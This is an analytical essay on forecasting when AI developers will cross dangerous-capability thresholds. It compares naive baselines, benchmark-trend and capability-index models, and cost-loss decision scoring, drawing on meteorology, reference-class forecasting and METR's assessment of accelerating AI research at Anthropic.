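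For a forecaster without skill, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, preferred forecasting the long-run rate to forecasting the most common outcome. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who cannot tell the occasions apart does best by saying 30% each time, which scores 0.21 on the scale used here (half of Brier's). Saying "no rain" every time would score a worse 0.30. Forecasters don't know the 30% in advance, so Brier suggested estimating it from climate records. If the records gave 20%, the score would be 0.22, barely worse than 0.21. On his reasoning, the modal baseline, which always forecasts the most common outcome, is a weaker test than the long-run rate.

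Meteorologists' two standard baselines are climatology, which is the long-run rate, and persistence, which assumes that the next value will equal the last one. For capability thresholds, persistence means predicting that a developer's next model will have the same rating as its current one, and so will reach no new threshold. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, reports general agreement that the most accurate naive method should be the reference. He adds that a weighted mix of climatology and persistence is more accurate than either one, and that using the mix as the reference lowers forecasters' skill scores. Murphy was surprised that the idea had made so little difference to practice, which the lower scores may partly explain.

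Psychologists arrived at a similar rule by studying how people make mistakes. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) argued that people rely on details of the case at hand, even scanty and unreliable ones, and neglect the outcomes of similar cases. They recommended starting from the average for similar cases and adjusting only as far as the evidence is predictive. For example, a publisher whose hunches about sales have proved worthless should predict average sales for every book.

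Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned this into reference-class forecasting, a method for large building projects. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project within it. Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's story of a team whose members expected to need 18 to 30 months to write a school curriculum. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team finished eight years later.

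Flyvbjerg found that rail projects cost 44.7% more than forecast on average, and that the forecasts had not improved in 70 years. He blames bad forecasts partly on optimism and partly on deliberate misrepresentation by people who want their project approved. A baseline drawn from past outcomes avoids both problems because it doesn't use anyone's opinion of the new project.

AI developers are in a similar position to the planners. They know more than anyone about their next model, but they have a stake in the forecast, because predicting that a crossing is near commits them to expensive safeguards. Nobody has shown that their forecasts are biased, and they have published too few for anyone to check. Still, outsiders can calculate a baseline from public determinations, which the EU's AI Office could compare with a company's estimate.

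Developers may object that every model is different. Forecasters for the A-Train, a rail project, made the same objection about projects, and *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) replies that projects can differ physically and still be statistically similar, which is all a statistical forecast needs. That is correct, but transport researchers had enough finished projects to demonstrate the similarity, and five threshold crossings are too few to demonstrate it for AI models.

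### How to build each baseline

The modal baseline takes the least work, since it gives every future crossing a probability of 0. The next simplest baseline is the overall rate, which is the number of crossings divided by the number of determinations. For the rated releases in the record above, that rate is 23%.

For a cohort rate, the forecaster does the same division within a group of comparable cases. The cases can be grouped by period. Three of the seven rated releases from 2025 brought a crossing (43%), compared with two of the 15 from 2026 (13%). Grouping by developer gives 20% for OpenAI and 29% for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. The forecaster can also group by capability rank, separating the most capable models of their time from the rest. This is probably the most relevant grouping for thresholds, because a model well behind the leaders has little chance of reaching a level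 that they have not.

Questions about dates need a rule that spreads probability over time. The simplest is a constant hazard, which assumes that a developer is as likely to cross a threshold in one month as in any other, however long the threshold has stood. If λ is the monthly rate, the probability that nothing happens for h months is exp(−λh), so the probability of a crossing within h months is

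P = 1 − exp(−λh).

OpenAI's record has three crossings in 88.5 months of total waiting time, or one per 29.5 months. This makes λ about 0.034 per month and the chance of crossing a given threshold within a year 33%. Counting each Critical threshold only from the month when OpenAI reached the High threshold below it cuts the total waiting time to 56 months and raises the one-year chance to 47%. With only three crossings, the usual 95% interval around that 47% runs from 12% to 85%.

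Developers behind the leader can also be forecast with a lag baseline, which adds the typical delay before others follow to the date the first developer crossed the threshold. In biology, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic within about three months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models' benchmark results on a common scale, allows a rough check. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and the top ten were within about 0.2 units of one another, so the tenth was about 0.2 ÷ 0.55 = 0.36 years behind the first, or a little over four months. However, this scale measures general ability, and a developer can match a rival's general ability without matching its dangerous capabilities.

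For projects that seem too different to compare, Kahneman and Tversky recommended comparing a different quantity. For example, development costs vary enormously between technologies, but the percentage by which projects exceed their budgets may not. The lag rule similarly uses the delay between the first developer and the next, which might be comparable in biology and cyber even if the dates are unrelated. The rule cannot forecast when the first developer will reach a threshold, and leaving out developers that have not followed yet makes the typical delay look too short.

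### A record of forty determinations

An invented record of 40 determinations, five of which are crossings, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Four of the ten determinations about frontier releases (the most capable models of their time) are crossings, compared with only one of the other 30. The richer model's score of 0.078 is also invented.

| Forecast | Probability of a crossing | Brier score | Richer model's improvement |
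|---|---|---|---|
| Modal rule | 0 for every release | 0.125 | 38% |
| Overall rate | 12.5% for every release | 0.109 | 29% |
| Cohort rate | 40% for frontier releases, 3.3% for others | 0.084 | 7% |
| Richer model | Different for each release | 0.078 | |

The modal rule is right 87.5% of the time and misses every crossing. The cohort rate's score comes from adding up the expected errors in the two groups:

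(10 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 30 × 1/30 × 29/30) ÷ 40 ≈ 0.084.

All three percentages in the last column are correct, and a company could truthfully quote 38% when advertising its model. But anyone could get about seven-eighths of the improvement over the modal rule by counting crossings in two groups. The rest could easily be luck, because a forecaster who copied the cohort rate for 39 releases and said 66% instead of 40% for a single frontier release that then crossed would also score 0.078.

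Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, explain why a single overall rate is often too easy to beat. They imagine two islands whose weather is impossible to predict. The forecasters on each island draw at random from their own island's climate, so they have no skill. But if a scorer pools the islands and uses one shared rate as the baseline, the forecasters appear skilled, and they appear more skilled the more the two climates differ. Hamill and Juras recommend analysing each climate separately. In the invented record, someone who knows only whether a release is a frontier release improves on the overall rate by 23%. That knowledge is useful, but it doesn't require foresight about any particular model.

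A 7% improvement isn't necessarily trivial either. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* points out that forecasters often can't achieve a perfect score because part of the uncertainty is outside their control. If chance largely decides which four of the ten frontier releases cross a threshold, 7% may be most of the improvement anyone could achieve.

The overall and cohort rates also benefit from being calculated from the same 40 cases they are used to forecast, so they would do worse on new cases. We can estimate how much worse by forecasting each case using only the others in its group, which multiplies the score of a group of n cases by n² ÷ (n − 1)². The overall rate then scores 0.115 and the cohort rate 0.100. If the richer model's forecasts all came before the outcomes, it improves on the cohort rate by 22%.

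If the analyst also tuned the richer model on these 40 cases, its figure of 0.078 overstates its accuracy too, probably by more, because it has more settings to tune. A fair comparison needs a backtest in which every method forecasts each outcome using only data from before that outcome.

### First crossings and fast progress

The modal rule cannot predict a first crossing. An overall rate has the same defect, because it is zero until a crossing occurs. Advocates of baselines reply that the rule is meant for scoring forecasts and that nobody should plan safeguards around it. A rate-based rule is also easy to fix. A common correction adds one crossing and one non-crossing to the record before dividing, so 20 determinations with no crossings give a forecast of 1/22, or about 5%.

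The forecaster can also borrow a rate from other domains. The 47% figure for OpenAI's High threshold in self-improvement is based on crossings in biology and cybersecurity, but there is no strong reason to expect self-improvement to follow the same timetable. The founders of the approach acknowledged this limit. Flyvbjerg concedes that forecasts from past cases may miss outcomes without precedent and that new technologies make it harder to choose a class. Kahneman and Tversky thought that some questions, such as when researchers would find a cure for leukaemia, had so little relevant history that experts had to rely on the details of the case. For a threshold that no developer has reached, a baseline is still useful for scoring forecasts but is of very little use to planners.

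Past rates can also mislead when progress is fast. *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98* (Wilks 2000) describes a version of this problem in weather forecasting. The US National Weather Service gave the chances that coming months and seasons would be cool, near normal or warm by the standards of 1961–90, when each had happened a third of the time. The later years were warmer and wetter, and the forecasters had not allowed for this. Their skill scores were very low, although they could tell which periods were more likely than others to be warm.

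Wilks's example supports the objection, but it doesn't favour expert judgement over baselines, since the people who missed the change were experts with much more information than a historical rate. A more recent reference period would have helped. Fast progress also doesn't necessarily make old rates too low. For AI releases, the 2025 rate of 43% was too high, and applying it to the releases of 2026 would have scored 0.203, much worse than the modal rule's 0.133. Models improved quickly in 2026, but developers also rated many smaller versions and updates, and a developer can cross each threshold only once.

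Meteorologists include the trend in the baseline, which seems the best reply to the objection about fast progress, although it blurs the boundary between a baseline and a richer model. In 1997, Knaff and Landsea developed a control forecast for El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. Lloyd-Hughes (2004) describes it as a statistical combination of climatology, persistence and the recent month-to-month trend. Meteorologists treat it as a "no skill" forecast that more sophisticated models have to beat. By that standard, drawing a straight line through past results does not yet show skill. Where AI results follow a steady trend, a richer model should have to beat the trend line as well.

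### Choosing a cohort without bending it

The objection about cohorts is harder to answer because there is no neutral way to choose one. Flyvbjerg wants a cohort broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough for a true comparison, but many cohorts could meet both conditions. Kahneman and Tversky illustrate the trade-off with the example of a publisher assessing a new book. The publisher could compare it with all hardback novels, which would provide plenty of data but include very different books. The same author's earlier books would be a closer comparison, but there may be too few of them to include a success or failure like the new book's.

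Definitions of "frontier" vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses it for general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses it for models that outperform all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) is stricter and counts a model only if it scores higher than every earlier one on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A model that matches the leader's score six months later would be at the frontier under the first definition but not the third.

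Such differences could change which forecast scores better on the invented record, even if no forecast or outcome changes. Suppose an analyst who likes the richer model defines "frontier" loosely enough to include 20 releases, and the ten extra ones include no crossings. The cohort rate's score worsens to 0.104, and the richer model's improvement over it grows from 7% to 25%. A sceptic could use a tight definition that leaves six frontier releases, including the same four crossings. The cohort rate then scores 0.058, and the richer model is 35% worse.

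Fixing the cohort in advance removes this freedom. Before any outcomes are known, the analyst publishes the membership rule, the past period that supplies the rates, and how to count updates and sister models. The rule in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suits this purpose because anyone with the scores can apply it mechanically, but it still needs to specify the exact index. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a version of the Epoch index built from a different selection of benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

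A baseline that sorts models by their eventual scores also uses information the forecaster didn't have, because someone forecasting a year ahead doesn't know which releases will be at the frontier. For long-range forecasts, it would be fairer to sort developers by their rank on the day of the forecast.

An analyst who fixes the cohort in advance could still choose one that gives a weak baseline, so advocates also ask for several baselines side by side. If a company has to publish 38%, 29% and 7% together, readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the choice of cohort, and that most of the improvement comes from knowing which releases are at the frontier.

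Reporting many baselines creates a smaller problem. Murphy advised using the most accurate naive method, but an analyst who tries 20 cohorts and keeps the most accurate one has chosen the baseline with hindsight. It is better to name the main comparison beforehand and keep the list short. A small record also has too few cases to divide into many cohorts. In the invented example, if ten developers had each made three of the 30 other releases, the single crossing would give one developer a rate of 33% and the other nine a rate of zero.

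## The case for richer predictive models

Suppose a developer has made 20 releases without crossing a particular threshold. The add-one correction described above gives the next release a 1 in 22 chance of crossing. After 40 releases without a crossing, it gives 1 in 42. The forecast drops with every such release, even if each new model is more capable than the last and therefore closer to the threshold. People who favour richer models see this as the main flaw in baselines. Capability rises over time, so a past frequency understates the chance of the next crossing, and the error is largest just before the crossing.

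They also point out that better information exists. On the exploit-writing test described earlier, Astra scored far above GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which OpenAI rated below Critical. An overall rate would have given all three models the same probability. Someone with the scores could easily have picked out Astra, but outsiders usually see such scores only when the developer announces its decision.

Benchmark scores would have shown that most of the smaller models and updates that pulled down the 2026 crossing rate were well behind the flagships. The low rate is therefore less of a problem for this argument than it looks.

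### Extrapolating one benchmark

The simplest richer model is a line through past results on a single test. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes half of the time. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so a forecaster can estimate how long they take to double and extend the trend. If the best model today has horizon H₀, the threshold corresponds to horizon H*, and the doubling time is d, the wait is

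d × log₂(H* ÷ H₀).

METR's example cyber tier corresponds to a horizon of eight hours. If the best model can complete one-hour exercises, the horizon must double three times to reach that tier. At one doubling every seven months, METR's original estimate for general tasks, that would take 21 months.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's later revision of the estimate, reports that the growth rate rose from about 3.3-fold a year to about 10-fold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. At the new rate, the model in the example would reach the tier in under 11 months. Part of the change came from METR adding longer tasks to the test and removing flawed ones. METR's original report had already noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but only six data points supported the faster rate.

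A revision that halves the expected waiting time reflects poorly on the original forecast. But a forecaster who only counted crossings would have had nothing to revise until a model crossed the threshold.

The forecaster also has to choose the shape of the curve, which is hard because a straight line and an accelerating curve can fit the same history almost equally well. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, fitted several curves to four measures of capability in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

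### Combining many benchmarks into one score

A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models have nearly solved it. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compares the five models with the highest scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. Their scores differ by at most 1.3 percentage points on SWE-bench, but by up to 9.1 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and up to 26.4 points on the harder Humanity's Last Exam. A trend fitted to SWE-bench alone would flatten even if the models were still improving.

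*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around this by estimating one capability number for each model from many tests at once, and Epoch's Capabilities Index uses the same approach. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. If some models have been tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, their results make it possible to place models from different years on one scale, even if not every model was tested on every benchmark.

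The forecaster next extrapolates the capability of the best models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this with a cutoff in October 2024 and cautions that a trend line does not account for what drives the trend. Every model that advanced the frontier after the cutoff was a reasoning model, a type that forecasters at the time had barely seen.

A capability score then has to become a probability of crossing a threshold, and logistic regression is the usual tool:

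P(crossing) = σ(a + b × C).

The forecaster takes past models with known scores and determinations and chooses a and b to make those determinations as likely as possible. In an invented example, the fitted curve gives a model with an index score of 160 a 50% chance of crossing the threshold, and b is 0.5 per point. A model that scores 157 then has an 18% chance. But the forecaster doesn't know the next model's score exactly. If 153, 157 and 161 are equally likely, the chances are 3%, 18% and 62%, which average 28%. A forecaster who uses only the central estimate will usually be too confident that a model expected to fall short of the threshold will do so.

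Nobody appears to have published such a regression for developers' thresholds, perhaps partly because the data for any single threshold can't produce a usable curve. If every model that the developer rated below the threshold scored lower than every model it rated above, a vertical step anywhere in the gap between the two groups fits perfectly, and the estimate of b goes to infinity. The analyst therefore has to combine data from several developers and domains, which again means treating their thresholds as equivalent.

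### From benchmark scores to harm

Determinations are not the only possible target. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose forecasting harmful uplift, which they measure as people's performance on a task with the model's help divided by their performance without it. A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means that people did five times as well. Trials with volunteers take months, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio for new models from public benchmarks:

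U = β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + … + βₙ × BMₙ.

Each BM is a benchmark score, and each β measures how much a higher score on that benchmark adds to uplift. The benchmarks would differ by domain, with, for example, biology exams for biological risk and exploit-writing tests for cyber risk. Developers would then run new trials as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift passed a preset level.

This may be the most useful of the proposals, because it targets what the thresholds are meant to capture. However, Vaccaro and colleagues have not fitted the equation, and their review of the evidence suggests that too little data is available. It lists nine evaluations of harmful tasks. Four of them published no uplift figure, and only one made its data public. That study, of 100 people doing research tasks, found a ratio of 1.15, which was not statistically significant.

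The published figures are also noisy. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic reported a ratio of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire bioweapons. When it tested the same model on that kind of task for the system card of its next generation of models, the ratio was 1.5 and not statistically significant. Any regression would have to be fitted to results like these, and there are so few that a regression on a handful of benchmarks could fit the noise almost perfectly.

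*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* attempts to extend the forecast from a model's capability to the damage it would cause. For each type of attack, expected annual harm is the number of attempts, times the probability that one succeeds, times the harm per success. The analyst estimates the probability of success by multiplying the probabilities of completing each stage of the attack. Suppose that attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success causes $5 million in harm, for an expected $100 million. If AI raised the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the expected harm would be $300 million, which is $200 million more than without AI's help.

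*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* bases its measure of cyber capability on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Its other cyber inputs are mostly the researchers' own illustrative guesses, as they state. For biology, they found too little evidence to calculate a threshold.

### A backtest of six methods

There is better evidence for the first step, predicting the benchmark scores themselves. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods on past data. Each method starts from either a model's release date or its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. It then takes one of three routes to a benchmark score:

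- a direct route, which fits an S-shaped curve from the date or compute to the score;
- a route through Elo, a rating from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one;
- a route through PC-1, the first principal component of many benchmark scores, which is a weighted combination that captures as much of the variation between models as a single number can.

The last two routes have two steps. The forecaster first fits a straight line from the date or compute to the intermediate measure, using only models that were the best so far. The forecaster then fits an S-shaped curve from that measure to the benchmark score, using all the models, since weaker ones should follow the same relationship. The forecaster assumes that general ability grows fairly steadily, while the score on any one benchmark rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off.

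Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group to predict scores in the second, then to the first two groups to predict scores in the third, and so on. For the full comparison, they counted only errors on frontier models. The table gives the average error, with benchmark scores scaled from 0 to 1, so 0.082 is about eight percentage points.

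| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Forecasting from release date through PC-1 did best. An intermediate measure did not always help, since going from compute through Elo was much worse than going directly. Release date beats compute for frontier models because the best models of a given month reflect that month's algorithms and budgets. The date gives very little information about an average release, and in a separate test on all the models, not just the frontier ones, it was the worst of the four predictors that Pimpale and colleagues tried.

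The backtest compares six methods, none of which is a naive rule such as predicting that the next frontier model will match the best score so far. It therefore shows which of these methods works better, but not whether any of them beats a naive baseline. The direct route from release date comes closest to such a baseline, because it only fits a trend over time. Compared with that route, going through PC-1 reduces the error by about a third and going through Elo reduces it by about a quarter. These gains are respectable, but they come from a small number of frontier models and, in some cases, from test periods of only two months.

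### The forecasts for 2026

For their forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues chose the runner-up in the backtest, release date to Elo to benchmark. Developers no longer publish training compute for most frontier models, and many models lack some of the scores that PC-1 requires, but nearly all have an Elo rating. The forecasts were for agents, models that use tools to carry out long tasks, so the method was predicting a different kind of test from those in the backtest.

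Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for basic and optimised scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and extra attempts. They forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench with problems checked by people; Cybench, a set of hacking challenges; and RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering and is scaled so that human experts score 1.

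| Benchmark | Basic scaffolding, January 2026 | Optimised scaffolding, January 2026 | When agents reach a high score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates assume optimised scaffolding except for RE-Bench. Elsewhere, the paper gives the two SWE-bench forecasts as 55% and 85%, but the discrepancy doesn't matter in practice.

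Anthropic reported a SWE-bench Verified score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about the best result anyone had announced by January. The optimised forecast was therefore four to six points too high, well within the error seen in the backtest. SWE-bench's maintainers run models through a deliberately minimal agent, and Opus 4.5 scored about 74% with it. The basic forecast was some 20 points lower, a big miss even allowing for differences between the two set-ups. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it didn't account for models that spend more computation on reasoning while they work.

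A naive comparison is missing for these two forecasts, but it is easy to make. When Pimpale and colleagues wrote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their basic scaffolding and 62.2% with the best public one. Assuming no change would have produced errors of about 41 and 19 points, respectively, against roughly 20 and 6 for the richer model. The richer model clearly beat persistence, but this is weaker evidence that the Elo step was worth adding, because a simple trend line would also have predicted a large rise.

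### Why a score is not a threshold

Even with a perfect forecast of a benchmark score, we would not know whether the developer would announce that its model had crossed a threshold. The same score can also mean different things at different companies. Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by additional expected harm, while OpenAI defines its High threshold by what the model can do, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that a single model could meet OpenAI's definition and not DeepMind's. Anthropic had not yet set a cyber threshold in 2025 and dropped the category in version 3.0 of its policy, so the probability of a formal cyber crossing under that policy is zero regardless of the model's score.

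Some developers do connect a public score to a decision. Stelling and colleagues quote a policy that sets a threshold of 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. Once its models pass that threshold, the developer commits to putting a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards in place before substantial further development. A trend line could forecast quite well when the models will pass 50%, but the forecaster would learn only when the developer will start looking for dangerous capabilities, not whether it will find them.

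Defining the threshold by the score removes the need for a regression from score to determination. For AI research and development, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes measuring progress with a capability index, calculating the normal rate of improvement, and checking whether a new model breaks the trend by more than a set amount. Outsiders can check the result. But the threshold then depends on the choice of index, and regulators would have to accept that a jump in general test scores is a good enough sign of danger, which is more plausible for automated AI research than for biological weapons.

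A trend through published scores also mixes improvements in models with improvements in elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of a model. Better scaffolding alone raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 33% to 62.2%. That 29-point gain is about three times the average error of the method that Pimpale and colleagues chose. The forecasts based on optimised scaffolding are especially prone to this problem, since almost every data point came from a different set-up.

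Whether a model has reached a threshold depends on what a determined attacker could get out of it, perhaps with more computation, special training or weeks of practice. If two developers put different amounts of effort into finding this out, their scores won't be comparable. Forecasters can reduce the problem by fitting only results from one fixed set-up. The basic forecasts did this, but they turned out to be 20 points too low.

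### When the trend breaks

Every method above assumes that some past pattern will continue. In November 2026, METR published evidence that the pattern had changed at Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

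The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the faster rate, a score that the old trend predicted in 24 months would arrive in about 13, with an interval of 9 to 16 months.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, so forecasts that start from compute would have had no sign of the change from that input. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If that is roughly right, progress depends partly on how capable current models are, and a straight-line forecast would fall further behind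 actual progress as they improve.

METR also gave reasons to doubt the size of the change. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. The result also depends on where the analyst places the break. With the break at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's earlier estimates showed growth rising from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, they showed growth rising from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of more than four. Very few models had come out after either break, so a forecaster could have defended a wide range of dates for the next threshold.

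More information doesn't always improve a forecast, either. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. A forecast that used the 12-times figure directly would have been far less accurate than one that ignored it.

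A broken trend is also bad for baselines, because a rate calculated from earlier crossings reflects the old pace. Crossings are so rare that it could take years for the rate to show that the pace had changed, while benchmark scores showed the change within about a year. Supporters of richer models can fairly claim that forecasters can notice and correct these models' errors before the next crossing.

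It is less clear whether outsiders can notice accelerations in AI progress. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that data from public models alone left room to argue that progress had jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and was otherwise unchanged. Data from unreleased models made that hard to argue, and including it raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR saw both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and thought the public one understated the acceleration.

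Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions and wants Congress to demand the full version. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up.

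His second reason is serious, but it means the public has only the 1.9 figure and must trust METR for the rest. METR is independent and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, so it deserves considerable trust. Even so, nobody outside METR can rerun the analysis with a different break or test whether a simpler rule would have done as well.

Better data also didn't settle whether the threshold had been crossed. Thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Days later, Anthropic announced the negative finding on Mythos 5.2 discussed above. Even allowing for the difference between the models, a forecaster with METR's access could have measured the acceleration correctly and still mispredicted Anthropic's announcement.

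## The case for judging forecasts by the decisions they inform

The Brier score penalises a missed crossing and an equally confident false alarm by the same amount. But a false alarm leads a developer to build safeguards before it needs them, while a missed crossing leaves it with a dangerous model and no safeguards ready, perhaps for months. Some people therefore think average accuracy is the wrong standard, and would score a forecast by the consequences for a developer that acts on it.

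### When to prepare

Suppose that preparing for a crossing costs C, and that a crossing costs an unprepared developer L. Preparing costs C whatever happens. Not preparing costs L if the model crosses the threshold and nothing otherwise, so if the probability of a crossing is p, the average cost is pL. Preparing is cheaper when pL is greater than C, which gives the cost-loss rule:

prepare when p > C ÷ L.

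If C is 1 and L is 20, the developer should prepare whenever the probability exceeds 5%. This rule is right even when the probabilities are only a little above 5%, so that most of the preparations turn out to be unnecessary.

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces meteorologists' use of this rule to the early twentieth century and collects estimates of C/L from practice, including 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. It also relaxes two of the rule's assumptions. If preparation averts only part of the loss, the developer should divide C by the fraction averted, so safeguards that avert half of a loss of 20 raise the threshold from 5% to 10%. A risk-averse developer, who would pay extra to avoid a very large loss, should act at a lower probability than C/L, which seems reasonable for irreversible harms.

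### What each forecast costs

The invented record of 40 determinations, with four crossings among ten frontier releases and one among the other 30, shows how the rule works. Let C be 1 and L be 20, and assume that preparation averts the whole loss. The modal rule never prepares, so it suffers all five losses and costs 5 × 20 ÷ 40 = 2.5 per case. Always preparing costs 1. The cohort rule prepares for the frontier releases, because 40% is above 5%, but not for the others, because 3.3% is below it. It therefore pays for ten preparations and one loss:

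(10 × 1 + 1 × 20) ÷ 40 = 0.75.

With perfect foresight, the developer would prepare only for the five crossings, at a cost of 0.125 per case. The ranking changes with the size of the loss:

| Strategy | L = 2 | L = 5 | L = 20 | L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal rule (never prepare) | 0.25 | 0.625 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Always prepare | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall rate (12.5%) | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 | 1 |
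| Cohort rate | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Perfect foresight | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The cohort rule beats both fixed strategies only when L is between 2.5 and 30, because it never calls for preparation below that range and always does above it. For the most catastrophic risks, the valuable forecasting skill is ruling out crossings. When L is 50, for example, a forecast can save money only by identifying releases with less than a 2% chance of crossing.

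Forecasts can rank very differently by cost and by Brier score. The forecaster described earlier, who copied the cohort rate but said 66% instead of 40% for one frontier release that crossed, had a 7% better Brier score. The developer would have prepared for that release anyway, so the cost stays the same. Suppose another forecaster copies the cohort rate but says 6% instead of 3.3% for the one non-frontier release that crossed. The Brier score improves by only 1.5%, but the developer now prepares for that release too, and the cost falls from 0.75 to 0.275.

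Richardson's article explains the disagreement. The Brier skill score equals the overall saving for a group of users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only a tenth of those users would act at probabilities below 10%, the range where most decisions about dangerous capabilities probably belong. In Richardson's example, heavy rain fell on about 2% of occasions. The five-day forecasts had a Brier skill score of 0.06, yet the users who benefited most got about 60% of the saving that perfect forecasts would have given them.

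However, the cohort rule's advantage at L = 20 is fragile because it depends on estimating the non-frontier rate at below 5% from one crossing in 30. The add-one correction raises that rate to 2/32, or about 6%, and following the rule then means preparing in every case. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research partnership, similarly warns that users may save less than past data suggest if conditions change or if they chose their decision threshold from a small sample.

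### Lead time

The cost-loss rule assumes that a developer can put safeguards in place as soon as it decides to. If safeguards take six months, a forecast that first rises above C/L two months before the crossing is four months late. Advocates of the decision standard therefore also measure lead time, the time from when the forecast first exceeds C/L to the crossing.

Existing rules make some safeguards depend on what a developer expects. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, requires additional safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" Critical. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice requires a company to take measures before proceeding if it can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable.

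Acting at a low probability gives a developer more time. On the invented curve from the previous section, the chance of crossing the threshold rises from 5% at an index score of about 154 to 50% at 160. At the earlier growth rate of 15.5 points a year estimated for Anthropic, a developer who acts at 5% starts about four and a half months before one who waits for 50%. At the later rate of 28.8 points a year, the head start is only about two and a half months, so a forecasting method that gave enough warning at the earlier rate may now give too little.

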